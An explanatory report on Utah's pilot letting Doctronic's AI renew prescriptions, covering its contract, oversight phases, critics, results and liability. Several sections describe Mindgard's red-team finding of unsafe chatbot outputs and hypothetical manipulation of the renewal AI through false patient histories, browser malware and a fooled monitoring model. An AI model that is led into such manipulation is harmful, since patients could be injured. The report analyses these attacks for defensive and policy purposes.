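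An insurer has a financial reason to check a company's defences, because it pays if they fail. It can ask for test results before it offers cover and charge more for a product without them. But it has almost no past claims on which to base a price. An attack that injures a patient may also fall outside both cyber and malpractice insurance, because cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury and a malpractice insurer may argue that a break-in isn't malpractice. A hospital should ask both insurers, in writing, who would pay if an attacker altered a scan and a patient died.

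Accreditation carries the largest penalty. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that pass inspection by the state or an approved private body, and few hospitals could survive without its payments. But inspectors come every few years and must cover a whole hospital, so they can't evaluate a model. They could do a simpler check, such as picking one AI-assisted decision from a year earlier and asking the hospital for the records needed to rerun it.

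A hospital's last resort is to stop using the product. Its threat to do so is credible only if it can manage without the product, and a department that has reorganised its work around a triage model may not be able to. Temporarily returning to full human checking is a smaller step, which a hospital is more likely to take when the evidence is incomplete.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's first prescribing pilot shows how several of these tools worked in practice. Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot and a paid video service with doctors, wanted its AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor, which Utah law doesn't allow. In October 2025 the company, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month contract, published as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic,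 LLC*. The licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals, as long as Doctronic followed a list of safeguards.

A patient verifies their identity through an outside company, then sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. Software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions between doctors and pharmacies. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew any controlled substance, a legal category that includes opioids. The original contract lists 192 permitted products, from vitamins and eye drops to antidepressants and blood thinners.

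The contract has three phases, each with less human checking than the last. Doctors review each renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, and after it goes out for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The contract names the measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks.

The table shows how the contract divides the risks.

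| Party | What the contract gives it | What it still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | No state action for letting its AI authorise renewals | Safeguards, monitoring, patients' claims, and any losses the pilot causes the two state agencies |
| Doctor named as prescriber | No licensing action merely for being named, if the doctor has no contact with the patient | Possible malpractice claims |
| Pharmacist | A way to refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor | Ordinary professional duties |
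| The two state agencies | Power for the AI office to end the pilot at any time | Little financial risk, because Doctronic covers their losses |
| Patient | A human review on request, and the same right to sue as before | Proving what went wrong |

The office's FAQ says that a licensed doctor is accountable for every renewal and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic contract, in which the state gave up part of its power to discipline the doctor whose name is on the prescription. The doctor can still be taken to court.

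The contract's security clause requires reasonable protection against data leaks, separate systems for testing and live use, checks that nobody has altered the software, and regular updates against new threats. These are sensible measures against a break-in, but the clause doesn't mention attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection, and the contract requires no test against an adversary. The company also plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, with no stated screening of that data for poisoning.

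In the contract, Doctronic promised to log every decision point for later review, but it didn't commit to keeping the logs for a minimum period or to keeping old model versions. It also promised to store no more patient data than care and quality checks require, which protects privacy but could leave an investigator with too little data. The contract also exempts the AI from a rule requiring telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

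*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that Doctronic, the pilot's first company, had malpractice cover that held its AI to a doctor's standard. The FAQ says that participants must have such cover or insure themselves, but the published Doctronic contract doesn't require this, so the company either bought its policy voluntarily or agreed to it elsewhere.

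### The warning from Mindgard

In January 2026, the month most people in Utah first heard of the pilot, the security firm Mindgard warned Doctronic that its chatbot could be manipulated. Mindgard, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a report in March describing how its testers had got unsafe medical outputs from the chatbot.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the renewal system, and that the limits on which drugs the pilot can renew are set outside the model. The second point is a good one, because if ordinary software checks each order against a fixed list, no conversation with the model can add an opioid to that list.

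The first point is weaker. Doctronic wrote in its proposal to the state that its "AI-powered health assistant" would take the patient's history during a renewal, and it presented the pilot as an extension of that assistant's existing work. The two systems may well share weaknesses, but only a test of the renewal system could show whether they do. The reply also doesn't address the risk to users of the public chatbot, who get its advice without the pilot's drug list or doctors. By the company's count, the chatbot was serving tens of thousands of people a day.

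In practice, only Doctronic could act on the warning, because only it could change the chatbot. The contract gave the company a general duty to reduce known risks in the pilot but set no deadline. It also did not require Doctronic to tell the state about a researcher's findings, because the company must report only patients' complaints and bad health outcomes. The contract did not cover the public chatbot.

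About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that a third party's attack test had found potential vulnerabilities. Officials did not name the tester, which was probably Mindgard. They wrote that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", that hard stops prevented the supply of controlled drugs, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

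Those statements are reasonable, but they concern typical users, who aren't trying to fool the system, so they don't answer the tester's question. The lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence, because it covers only three months, and a doctor authorised every prescription in that time.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the pilot only once the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the drug is still working.

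The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the two agencies noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and that the board's role was advisory. They argued mainly that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The American College of Physicians (2026) took up the board's concerns in June and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

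The state's argument was sound for the first phase, but it no longer applies once the second phase begins and the AI sends out renewals before a doctor has seen them. The board was worried that the system would make mistakes, and the state addressed that concern, but neither letter mentioned attacks, although Mindgard's report was only weeks old.

### What the agreement figures measure

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal 97 percent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's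 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first doctor accepted about 66 of these, the second accepted about 4 more, and neither accepted the other 2. The doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in roughly 9 of the 28 cases it passed on.

These results are encouraging for an ordinary month, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent review. State officials told the board in undated slides, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

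Utah has set a stricter test for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements and then 9. At 91 percent agreement, Doctronic would have had about 22 disagreements in its first 250 requests, and even at 97 percent it would have had 7 or 8. The comparison is rough because a doctor's request for more information may not count as disagreement in Legion's case.

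These rates don't measure resistance to attack, because nearly all the patients were presumably honest. If one request in 500 were manipulative and the AI fell for every one, the agreement rate could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in a small sample.

An attack might not lower the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI, because the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient, or malicious software in the patient's browser, gave the AI a false history, the doctor would read the same false history and approve the renewal. The successful attack would then count as a case in which the doctor and the AI agreed.

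To measure how well the system resists attack, the state would need testers who pose as patients and try to get renewals they shouldn't have. It should count how many attempts get past the AI and, separately, how many get past the reviewing doctor. It should repeat the test after later adjustments. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more cases where it was overly cautious. That would help honest patients, but it might also make the system easier to manipulate.

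### Expansion, and where the pilot stands

After the criticism, the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug), and made the second phase harder to reach. Doctronic could originally move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250, and the office still has to approve the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the contract, the whole list would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Even 250 prescriptions without a harmful error would only show that the true rate of such errors in that group is probably below 1.2 percent.

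On 5 October 2026 the office announced three more pilots. August AI will renew long-term medicines, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will write first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals, a heavy load for a small office that plans to have outside experts review each one.

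The Nolla agreement is stricter than Doctronic's. To advance, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement with doctors and may not miss a single "hard stop", a rule that sends an unsuitable patient to a doctor (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, and the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

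Nolla's software scores acne from photographs that patients take themselves, so they control the picture before any safeguard can act on it. The short drug list limits the harm, because a patient who fooled the model completely would get an acne cream whose likely side effects are mostly redness and peeling. Pregnancy is a hard stop, but the app can presumably apply it only if the patient reports being pregnant.

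For its care pilots, the office now describes outside auditors who stress-test the system's safeguards. That is closer to what Mindgard did, and it could apply to Doctronic too.

Doctronic was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The company told Fierce Healthcare that doctors would check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires them to check every case afterwards. The pilot's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The office may extend the pilot, but there appears to be no public statement of whether it has.

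### Which limits protect the patient

The table considers what somebody might try to get from the renewal system by manipulating the conversation.

| Aim | Main obstacle | Could a fooled model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An opioid or other controlled drug | Fixed drug list | No, if ordinary software applies the list |
| A new drug or a higher dose | Record of the existing prescription | Not if software compares the order with the pharmacy network's record |
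| Another person's medicine | Identity check by an outside company | Probably not |
| More of a drug that the patient should have stopped | The AI's questions, and a doctor's review | Yes, because both rely on the conversation |
| Bad medical advice during the chat | A second AI that monitors conversations | Possibly, since it reads the same text |

The limits outside the model provided most of the protection against deliberate attack. They also inconvenience honest patients very little, because a person who wants the same dose of a blood-pressure drug never runs into them. The contract doesn't specify what happens when the pharmacy network has no record of a prescription. The system should send those cases to a doctor, since the only proof left is a photograph the patient supplied.

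The doctor's review was the main safeguard against ordinary errors. It also gave some protection against attacks that leave visible signs, such as a strange request or an odd history. This protection will shrink in the second phase and nearly disappear in the third. Before then, the state could require the AI to check drug interactions against the pharmacy network's records instead of relying only on the patient's answers.

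### Who would compensate an injured patient?

The contract preserves every legal remedy patients already had, but it doesn't specify which one applies. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, supported parts of the design, including doctors' review of early cases, in *JAMA Health Forum*, where *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) first appeared. But TechTarget reported that she found the contract unclear on whether Doctronic is accountable if its errors injure patients.

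The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, and that courts haven't worked it out "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". If a court treats the AI like a doctor, the patient has to show that a competent doctor would have refused the renewal. If it treats the AI as a product, the patient has to show a defect, and may first have to argue that software is a product. The named doctor could reply that they never saw the patient. Mello thinks most of the drugs on the list are low-risk, and is more concerned that the AI's role will grow without equally careful review.

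The state has since told the board that it updated the terms to clarify liability and improved the requirements on health records. The FAQ also bars companies from broadly disclaiming responsibility for medical harm in their user terms. These changes help, but a ban on disclaimers doesn't define the standard the company has to meet.

An attack would make the claim even harder. Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner rivaroxaban asks the system to renew his ibuprofen, and malicious software in his browser deletes rivaroxaban from his answers. (Both drugs are on the original list.) The AI finds no interaction, the renewal goes through, and he has a serious bleed. Doctronic's log would make it look as if he had left out the blood thinner, so the company could blame him, and a court might reduce or refuse his compensation.

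The pharmacy network's record might show that he had been collecting rivaroxaban for months. If the system had fetched that record and ignored it, he would have a good case against the company. If it had never requested the record, his lawyer could argue that a check costing almost nothing would have prevented the injury. But he would need to know exactly what the system had received and from whom, and the contract doesn't oblige Doctronic to keep that information for any set period.
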